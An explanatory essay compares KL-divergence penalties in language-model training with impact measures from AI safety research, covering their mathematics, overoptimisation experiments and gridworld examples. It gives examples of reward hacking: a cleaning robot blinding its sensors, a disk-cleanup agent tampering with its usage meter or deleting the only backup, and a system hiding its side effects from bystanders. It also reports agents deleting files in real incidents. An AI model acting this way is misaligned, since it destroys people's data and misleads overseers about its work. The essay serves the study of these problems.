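# Divergence from a Reference Policy as an Impact Measure

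## Two ways of telling an optimiser to stay close

Designers of AI systems can rarely write down everything they want. They write down a score and let a program search for behaviour that scores well, but that behaviour may also have effects they didn't want. One common precaution is to make the program stay close to a reference point. Developers who train language models often subtract from the score a penalty for divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Researchers on impact measures, a separate tradition in AI safety, subtract a penalty for changing the world relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

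The two look similar because each subtracts from a score a distance from something the designers already trust. The penalty on divergence takes a few lines of code, but the penalty on impact requires a formal definition of what counts as a change to the world, which has turned out to be hard to produce. It would be very convenient if the divergence penalty could serve the same purpose.

### Policies, proxies and human feedback

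This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, improves by trying things and collecting rewards. At each moment the agent faces a situation, called a state, and takes an action, which may lead to a new state. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Even a thermostat has a policy, such as switching the heating on with probability one when the temperature is below 19 degrees. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. For the thermostat, this might be the temperatures over one night and what it did at each of them.

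For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model itself is the policy, because it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the model can run commands on a computer, the state also includes the computer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these techniques to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

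The reward model's score is a proxy reward, meaning that training pushes it up but it only approximates what the designers want. For tasks with checkable answers, developers often replace the reward model with a program that verifies the result. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course based on the book that such rewards are much less prone to exploitation. They are still proxies, though, because a set of software tests, for example, will pass some bad code.

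### Divergence in nats

The usual measure of distance between policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a reference policy π_ref, both responding to a prompt x with some output y, the definition is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

To calculate the divergence, we divide each possible output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm. We then average these logarithms, weighting each output by its probability under the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

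Suppose the reference answers some question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Four possible new policies then have these divergences:

| How often the new policy answers "no" | KL divergence of new policy from reference (nats) | Same formula with the two policies swapped (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.11 | infinite |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 2.30 | infinite |

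If the reference gives an outcome probability p, making that outcome certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. In the bottom row, p is one tenth.

The two columns of results differ because KL divergence is not symmetric. Reinforcement learning puts the new policy first. In that order, a policy that never gives the reference's rare answer has a divergence of about a tenth of a nat, while a policy that gives only that answer has a divergence about twenty times as large. This order penalises a policy, in Lambert's words, for "putting mass where the reference would not", and the penalty is infinite if the new policy ever does something to which the reference gives zero probability. With the order swapped, the penalty is infinite if the new policy never does something that the reference sometimes does.

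For a long answer, the log-ratios of the tokens add up. Developers estimate the total by sampling answers from the new policy, scoring the sampled tokens under both models and subtracting one set of log-probabilities from the other. The calculation uses only the two models' outputs, so it doesn't measure what happens when somebody reads the answer or a computer executes it.

A KL penalty subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, where β is the penalty per nat, and training maximises the result. A KL budget caps the divergence. In the example above, with β at 0.5, a policy that always answers "no" incurs a penalty of about 1.15 points, which a high enough reward for "no" will outweigh. Under a budget of one nat, the new policy can answer "no" at most about 69% of the time, however high the reward.

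The two methods have overlapped in practice. According to Lambert, the first application of RLHF to language models set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β, raising it when the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below, by at most 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at about the same divergence. Later practice went back to a small fixed β, and several 2026 recipes for training agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty to a reference at all. These recipes omit the penalty for the models with the most opportunity to change something outside the conversation, since agents can run commands.

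### A score that misleads and a score that leaves things out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If the robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none, or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. It would then earn a high reward while the office stayed dirty, which the paper calls reward hacking. Overoptimisation is a broader term for raising the proxy reward past the point where the true objective starts to fall.

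Their other example is an agent whose only reward is for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. The agent will probably knock over the vase. Here the reward is accurate about the box but omits the vase, so even a tiny gain in speed is reason enough to break it. The broken vase is a side effect: a change to the world that the task did not call for. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase is easy, but the room also holds electrical sockets, walls and other things that nobody thought to list.

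The two dangers come about differently, even though they could be seen as one problem. Amodei and colleagues class both as the result of a wrong objective function, and if the designers' true objective includes the vase, a score that omits it is another bad proxy. But covering up a mess to fool a sensor takes some searching for tricks, and a system that searches less hard is less likely to find the trick. Knocking over a vase takes no ingenuity, so a mediocre robot will do it as readily as a brilliant one. Limiting how hard a system optimises is therefore a more natural remedy for the dirty office than for the broken vase.

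Researchers proposed impact measures to address side effects such as the broken vase. An impact measure quantifies how much an agent changes the world, or changes what can still be achieved in it, relative to a baseline. Amodei and colleagues suggest either subtracting this impact from the reward or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. The same choice between a penalty and a cap arises for divergence from a reference policy, measured in nats. The hope is that side effects are similar across tasks (knocking over furniture is bad for painting robots and cleaning robots alike), and that they tend to be harmful on average because the present state of the world already reflects many human preferences.

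The first difficulty is choosing a baseline. An agent penalised for every difference from the initial state has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, including those that other people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive avoids this, but passivity is hard to define. For example, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not passive in any useful sense. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reviews the proposals that followed, which differ both in the baseline and in how they measure deviation from it. An early suggestion by Amodei and colleagues sounds a lot like language-model training. It starts with a policy that is known to be safe, though not very good at the task, and improves it from there.

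### Four ways to free disk space

A small example keeps the two dangers apart. A company tells an AI agent to free disk space on one of its servers. The score is the amount of free space that the server's disk-usage meter shows at the end, and the agent also writes a short log of its work. It could follow any of four plans:

- Plan A: clear the cache, a store of temporary files that other programs can rebuild whenever they need them.
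- Plan B: clear the same cache, but write the log in an unusual language, say Latin.
- Plan C: delete the company's only backup.
- Plan D: tamper with the disk-usage meter so that it shows free space that does not exist.

Plan A is what the company wanted. Plan B frees the same amount of space, and at worst an administrator has to get the log translated. Plan C also frees space, and the meter reading is correct, but the company loses something the score didn't cover and may not find out until it needs the backup. Plan D frees no space. In the cleaning robot example, plan C corresponds to breaking the vase and plan D to covering the mess.

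The plans also differ as text. A and B leave the server in practically the same condition, but their logs have hardly a word in common. A and C could both be one ordinary delete command, differing only in the name of a folder.

Plan C has real counterparts. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* on an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covered an incident at the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge*. According to the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources, an agent with access to the production server deleted the finished season, and the backup system failed. The raw footage survived. The cause is disputed. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed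 "the human factor", not AI.

### Two entries in a research agenda

Researchers have treated limiting impact and limiting optimisation as separate problems since at least 2016. That year, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight open research areas for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. "Impact Measures" and "Mild Optimization" are consecutive entries on the list.

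The agenda's section on impact measures calls for a penalty on unnecessary side effects that spares the intended ones. A system that builds a house for a homeless family should have the large effect of giving them somewhere to live, without stripping the neighbouring houses for materials. A penalty on all change does not distinguish between these effects. Under such a penalty, the system might do best by building the house and then keeping the family out, since an empty house disturbs the local economy less than an occupied one.

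Mild optimisation limits the effort a system puts into its goal, so that it does the job pretty well and then stops. The agenda illustrates the problem with a system that is told to make 1,000 paperclips and uses every resource it has to make sure that there are 1,000 and that its sensors have not miscounted. Taylor and colleagues discuss the proposal nearest to a reference policy, the quantilizer, under mild optimisation rather than under impact measures. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 1% of actions under some chosen distribution instead of taking the best one.

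The same entry describes how a system can optimise an impact penalty too hard. A system penalised for its side effects might devote great resources to discreetly preventing bystanders from noticing it as it works. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a page from an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas, extends the point to a system whose task is to paint one car pink. If the system has low impact as a goal but no mildness, it will search through strange plans to reduce its measured impact in the twentieth decimal place, and it is likely to exploit any subtle flaw in the measure. Mildness without a limit on impact is no safer, because a plan that took little effort to find could still end with galaxies full of pink cars. Arbital therefore calls for both properties, as does the agenda in its conclusion.

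These arguments rest on imagined scenarios, not experiments, but they make a good case that mildness and low impact are different goals. They do not settle whether a single technique could serve both, and the mathematics gives some reason to wonder whether one could. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered measuring an AI's impact as the divergence between two probability distributions over worlds, one given that the AI is switched on and the other given that it is off. KL divergence was the obvious candidate, but it failed on a technicality. The event "the AI is on" has probability one in the first distribution and zero in the second, so the divergence is always infinite, for the same reason as the infinite entries in the yes-or-no table. The paper suggested other, bounded divergences and left open whether they would work.

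So divergence was already a candidate for measuring impact, but it compared worlds instead of actions. There is a simple argument that staying close to a reference policy is a form of low impact. If the reference does no damage and the new policy behaves in almost the same way, the new policy should do little damage. The main difficulty is with "almost the same way", because a KL penalty compares what two policies are likely to do, while the company with the full disk cares about what is left on its server afterwards.

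## Why language-model training penalises divergence

A KL penalty changes which policy is best, and there is an exact formula for the result. For a single prompt, let r(y) be the proxy reward for a response y. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy takes the reference's probability for each response, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

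$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. When we substitute this into the objective, the reference cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls π\* the exponential tilt of the reference.

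Suppose a user asks for an opinion on an essay, and the model has three possible responses. The reward model overrates the third.

| Response | Proxy reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief comment | 1 | 60% | 47% | 8% |
| Detailed critique | 2 | 39% | 50% | 38% |
| Extravagant praise | 4 | 1% | 3% | 54% |
| *Divergence from reference (nats)* | | 0 | 0.05 | 1.97 |

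At β = 2, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 1.6. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 7.4. Praise scores two points more than the critique, so at the lower β its odds relative to the critique rise 55-fold, enough to overcome the reference policy's 39-to-1 preference for the critique.

The formula also implies that a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, for any β.

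### Fluent text and a reliable score

The oldest reason for the penalty is to keep the text readable. Without it, the best policy in the example is to praise every essay extravagantly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and cites work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which training on reward alone made a model's output less fluent and less varied. In *Regularization*, Lambert says such runs can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches badly wrong answers.

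This reason assumes that the reference usually produces good text, which is generally true, and that variety is worth keeping. Korbak and colleagues argue that even with a perfect reward we would not want a model that produces only the best text. Their argument is convincing for stories but less so for questions with one right answer, and they acknowledge a case for caring only about the best output in translation or summarisation. If variety matters, designers could also include it in the reward, although it is hard to specify. The paper's broader claim that reward maximisation without divergence minimisation leads to degeneration now looks too strong, since several of the 2026 recipes for agents have no penalty and still produce working models.

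Penalising divergence also keeps the policy near responses for which the proxy reward is meaningful. A reward model has little basis for scoring responses unlike any in its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers beyond the point where length helps.

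This protection assumes that the reward model's errors are small near the reference and that a small divergence keeps the policy in that region. The second assumption is only partly true, because KL divergence is an average and a small value still allows large changes in the probability of rare responses. In the example, a divergence of two nats is enough to raise extravagant praise from 1% of responses to more than half. Gao and colleagues warn that very small, well-targeted changes to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. The protection is weaker still if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few responses get enormously inflated scores.

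### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley offer a more principled reason. Bayes' theorem updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling. The formula for π\* has the same form, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Since maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the divergence from π\*, training amounts to variational inference, a standard method of approximating a Bayesian posterior. On this view, the penalty is no longer an ad hoc fix, and designers can choose the distribution they want and decide separately how to reach it. If they want a chatbot that never swears, for instance, they can set the probability of every response containing a swear word to zero and rescale the rest.

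The equivalence is a theorem, but it justifies the penalty only if the reference makes a good prior. A prior is supposed to express what somebody believes before seeing the evidence, while a language model's probabilities reflect how often it would produce each text. The two are close for a system meant to predict or imitate human writing, but not for an agent deciding which files to delete, because how often the reference deletes backups isn't a judgement about whether they should be deleted.

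The evidence can also be wrong. If the reward model overrates praise, the posterior will contain too much praise, even though the update followed Bayes' theorem. The theorem also doesn't determine what β should be. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on such settings, and that it doesn't explain why the average reward in one set of experiments rose roughly with the square root of the divergence. The Bayesian reading describes well what the penalty does, but it doesn't show that the result is desirable.

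### Small steps and a fixed reference

Training can also become unstable if the policy changes too much at once. Each update uses responses sampled from a recent version of the policy, and these samples are a poor guide to a very different policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF, therefore limits how far each update moves the policy from that recent version. Researchers call the permitted range a trust region.

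Developers sometimes describe the KL penalty as a stabiliser too, but closeness to the previous version of a policy is very different from closeness to a fixed reference. Suppose a developer solves the penalised objective exactly, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats this k times. The result is

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

so k rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/k. In the essay example, four rounds at β = 2 end at the policy in the last column, which praises 54% of essays. No round moves the policy by more than 0.16 nats from the one before, yet it finishes 1.97 nats from where it started. A trust region controls the pace of change and puts no limit on the total.

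Recent theory suggests that the two kinds of closeness can conflict. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many samples a model needs, on average, to produce a best response, and constructs a problem in which the base model needs at most six. On this problem, simple reinforcement learning drives the probability of the best response almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and it can take exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty to the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy also lets that probability fall almost to zero during training.

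The proposed remedy is to keep resetting the reference to the latest policy. Each round can then use a strong penalty, which keeps training stable, and the policy still reaches the optimum after enough rounds. The proofs cover single responses and a simplified class of models, so they may not carry over fully to agents that act over many steps.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides some experimental support. It reports that resetting the reference worked better in RLHF than either using a weaker fixed penalty or keeping the original reference and dividing β by the round number. According to the formula above, the β schedule and the resets have the same optimum in every round, so the difference in their results must come from the path that training takes. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near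 the region where the reward model was good in the previous round.

### Where the world comes in

These reasons concern the quality of text, the accuracy of a score, the updating of a distribution and the size of a training step, not the state of the world. Korbak and colleagues say that "we don't have a notion of state" for language models, which was reasonable in 2022 for systems that mostly wrote text.

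*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the mathematics to agents by giving the same proof for whole trajectories. The resulting optimum is attainable if the environment is deterministic. But the environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its contribution cancels from the ratio of probabilities and the penalty depends only on the actions.

Suppose the agent that has to free disk space can free the same number of gigabytes by clearing the cache or by deleting the backup. Both actions earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the reference's ratio between them. If the reference clears the cache 99 times for every time it deletes the backup, the trained policy will do the same, for any β above zero. This protects the backup, but only because the reference rarely deletes it, and the penalty would equally preserve a harmful tendency in the reference.

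### Measuring overoptimisation

The best-known measurements of how divergence affects a proxy come from a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI. They examined how the true objective changes as training raises the proxy reward. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

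The experiments used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the reference is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so even choosing the best of 1,000 responses diverges by only about 6 nats.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

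$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and further divergence lowers the gold model's score. The researchers chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so more optimisation was possible before the gold score fell. The size of the policy mattered much less, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

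However, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given score, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is an inadequate measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Knowing a safe KL budget for one method is therefore little help in choosing one for another.

Their most surprising result was that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty weight β. A run with a penalty did no better than a run without one at the same divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, and since it also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, they set it to zero in all their other experiments.

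*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) largely accepts this result and says that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. But the result may not generalise. The researchers who reported it warned that it could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO also restrains each update, so even their runs without a penalty had a trust region.

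The penalised runs also reached higher proxy scores at the same divergence, so the two procedures must have produced different policies that the gold model happened to rate equally. A developer who cares about something the gold model doesn't score can't assume that the procedures are interchangeable. The later experiments with resets also found that more training steps between resets gave a better gold score for a given divergence, so how a policy is trained can matter as well as how far it diverges. The comparison with early stopping is probably right for the 2022 setup, but it isn't a general law.

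Later work better supports the finding that the true score rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how large the KL budget should be. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as

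$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget in nats. A budget much larger than ln M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. Since the logarithm grows so slowly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the useful budget. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with R² between 97% and 99%, although they tested best-of-n and direct reweighting of responses, not reinforcement learning.

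All of this work measures a gap between two scores for text. Gao and colleagues did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they advised against extrapolating their results to systems that can.

### Which recipes still use the penalty

The penalty remains standard when training uses a learned reward model. Lambert describes KL divergence from a reference as the most popular form of regularisation, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Practice is much more divided when the reward comes from a program that checks the model's output.

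Some developers have dropped the penalty to get better results. DAPO, a widely cited recipe for training reasoning models, omits it for this reason, according to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. His own group tested the penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0).

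Other developers keep a penalty but reset the reference policy during training. Huang and colleagues list ProRL and DeepSeek's models as examples. Liu and colleagues credit the resets in ProRL with solving the performance problem that led others to drop the penalty, while still preventing overfitting and keeping long training runs stable.

Whether the Kimi models are trained with a reference policy depends on what counts as one. Lambert says that the recipes from K2 to K3 use no KL penalty and no reference policy. Huang and colleagues treat K1.5 and K2 as examples of training with resets, because the objective contains the ratio between the new policy and the latest one. Both descriptions of K2 can be right, because nothing ties the model to its original version, but each round still keeps it close to the version from the previous round.

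Checked rewards are harder to exploit, which is one argument for dropping the penalty. A program that verifies a sum is just as accurate for an odd-looking answer as for an ordinary one, so there is less need to stay near the reference. But the penalty also affects how the policy distributes probability among answers that pass. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing. The formula for π\* multiplies the reference probability of every passing response by the same factor, so as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference restricted to responses that pass. When β is zero, every policy that always passes is equally good. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective then doesn't involve the base model.

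The disk-space agent shows how a very small penalty differs from none. If the agent passes whenever the meter shows 100 free gigabytes, it could pass by clearing the cache, deleting the backup or tampering with the meter. With a very small penalty, the optimal policy chooses among these plans in the same proportions as the reference policy. With no penalty, any mixture of them is optimal, and the one the agent learns depends on accidents of training. Training starts from the reference policy and may stay close to it in practice, but without a penalty the objective doesn't require it to.

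Developers of agents have become more concerned with a different kind of divergence. To save time, they often generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the text may come from a slightly outdated version of the policy. Small differences build up over a long task. Lambert reports that instability in TMax increased after about 10 agent turns and was absent below five. The GLM and Kimi recipes exclude tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions. This is again a trust region and does not tie the policy to the original model.

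A fixed reference can still help with this problem. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models on text from policies that were well out of date. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while some runs with a penalty of only β = 0.005 remained stable, depending on how the code calculated the penalty.

### What the code actually penalises

Developers can only estimate the divergence from samples, and common ways of building that estimate into training give the wrong signal.

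Changing a policy changes both the log-ratio for each response and how often each response occurs, and both changes affect the divergence. A program that simply differentiates its estimate of the divergence captures only the change in the log-ratios. Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the consequences for commonly used estimators in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

The simplest estimator, often called k1, is the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref). Subtracting it from the reward, as PPO-style RLHF does, gives the correct gradient. If a developer adds it to the training loss instead, its gradient averages to zero, so what looks like a KL penalty in the code adds only noise.

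A second estimator, k3, equals π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref). It has the same average as k1 and usually varies less between samples. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, adds its KL penalty to the loss, as Lambert notes, and the usual form of that penalty is k3. Tang and Munos showed that differentiating k3 gives the signal for the opposite divergence, with the reference first and the new policy second. That objective has a different optimum:

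$$\pi^*_{\text{swapped}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the essay example, the two optima compare as follows:

| Response | β = 2, KL as stated | β = 2, swapped | β = 0.5, KL as stated | β = 0.5, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief comment | 47% | 39% | 8% | 10% |
| Detailed critique | 50% | 37% | 38% | 10% |
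| Extravagant praise | 3% | 24% | 54% | 80% |

At β = 2, the intended penalty holds praise to about 3% of responses, while the swapped one lets it reach 24%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each version pulls a response back towards the reference. The correct pull is ln(π/π_ref), which keeps growing as the response becomes more common. With k3 in the loss, the pull is 1 − π_ref/π, which never exceeds one. For a response that has become 54 times as likely, the correct pull is about 4 and the k3 version is about 0.98. The k3 penalty is therefore too weak when a policy has started doing something the reference rarely did, which is when a designer would most want it to work. It is far too strong when a response has become less likely. If the response is 54 times less likely, the correct upward pull is about 4 and the k3 version is 53, which can cause explosive updates.

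For long texts, the code usually adds up separate losses for each token, which ignores how an early token changes the divergence of later ones. According to Tang and Munos, the k3 version of this summed loss does not follow the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

Shah and colleagues tested the effects of this choice by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with each estimator placed either in the reward or in the loss. Putting k1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse. Putting k3 in the loss, as GRPO does, was stable but did worse than putting k1 in the reward. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

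## What impact measures compare, and why

Unlike a KL penalty, an impact measure needs a description of the world and a prediction of what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Researchers accepted this extra work because they wanted protection against harms nobody had thought to list.

### Penalising change itself

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans split what designers want into two parts, the task and everything else. Designers can usually describe the task, but they could never finish listing everything that should stay as it is. Since people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for that list. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call avoiding other changes the "do nothing else" part of the problem.

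Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue in *Conservative Agency* that an agent that preserves its options lets its designers repair their mistakes, even ones they don't yet know about. Designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does, and correct the reward. That correction solves the problem if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot has broken expensive equipment.

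These arguments favour slightly different penalties. The view that the present arrangement is good gives a reason to penalise any large change, while the aim of keeping mistakes correctable allows changes that somebody can undo, such as rearranging furniture.

Most proposals fit one formula, which Lindner and colleagues use to organise the field:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

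Here R_spec is the reward the designers wrote, s_t is the state at time t, and b_t is the baseline state that s_t is compared with. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and the strength λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized, as β does in a KL penalty.

Penalizing impact instead of forbidding it lets an agent make irreversible changes when the reward is large enough. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare breaking a vase on the way across a room with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette. With a penalty, the small gain from a shorter path doesn't justify breaking the vase, but the large reward for the omelette justifies breaking the eggs.

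### The world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a measure that would restrain even a very powerful AI. Their AI maximises u − μR, where u is its goal, R is its impact and μ is the strength of the penalty. They cap u so that no achievement can outweigh an unlimited impact.

For the baseline, they imagine that a signal has to pass through a wire to switch the AI on, with a tiny chance that noise blocks it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. The designers choose a long list of variables that describe the world, and V stands for all their values together. The suggested variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and there might be billions of them. One version of the penalty is the largest gap in probability for any combination of values v:

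$$R = \max_{v} \left| P(V = v \mid X) - P(V = v \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. The hope is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them.

Comparing probabilities also keeps the penalty small for effects that nobody could have predicted. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter picks Alice over Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. The breakfast changed who won, but nobody could have predicted which way, so the two distributions are almost the same and the penalty is small. A measure that compared the actual course of events with a single alternative would count the breakfast as a huge impact. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities for this reason, but in 2021 they knew of no working method that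 did so.

Taylor and colleagues restate the proposal in terms of policies. The impact of a policy π is the divergence between the distribution of V when the system follows π and the distribution of V when it follows a null policy ∅:

$$\text{Impact}(\pi) = D\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is already a divergence from a reference policy, in this case the null policy. It compares distributions over what the world is like afterwards. A KL penalty has the same structure, but it uses the earlier model as the reference and compares distributions over what the system does.

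Even KL divergence could serve as D. It failed earlier because the comparison included the fact that the AI is on. The chosen variables leave that fact out, so the divergence is finite as long as every combination of their values that can occur with the AI on can also occur with it off.

The largest gap is a poor choice of D. Suppose that without the AI, a million combinations of values are equally likely, and that the AI shifts the world to a different million, also equally likely, with no overlap. No combination has changed in probability by more than one in a million, so R is only 0.000001. R is therefore large for an AI that steers the world to one particular outcome, but can be tiny for one that wrecks it unpredictably. Taylor and colleagues suggest using the earth mover's distance instead, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the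 other.

### Counting what can still be reached

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues developed at DeepMind, needs no list of variables. It asks which states the agent could still get to. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. With γ just below 1, distant states count slightly less than near ones. With γ equal to 1, the formula gives the probability of ever arriving. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, compared with the baseline state s′, over all the states in the set S:

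$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

In a world of six squares, arranged in two rows of three, the top row holds the agent, a vase and a goal, in that order, and the bottom row is empty. The agent can reach the goal in two moves by walking through the vase, which breaks it, or in four by going round. It can stand on five squares while the vase is intact and on all six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. With γ = 1, the agent can reach all of them from the start. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the five states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45, compared with zero for going round.

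If the goal square holds a coin that disappears when the agent collects it, there are 20 states. Even a careful agent loses access to the nine in which the coin is still there.

| | Can the agent return to the start? | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No coin, goes round the vase | Yes | 0 |
| No coin, breaks the vase | No | 0.45 |
| Collects coin, goes round the vase | No | 0.45 |
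| Collects coin, breaks the vase | No | 0.70 |

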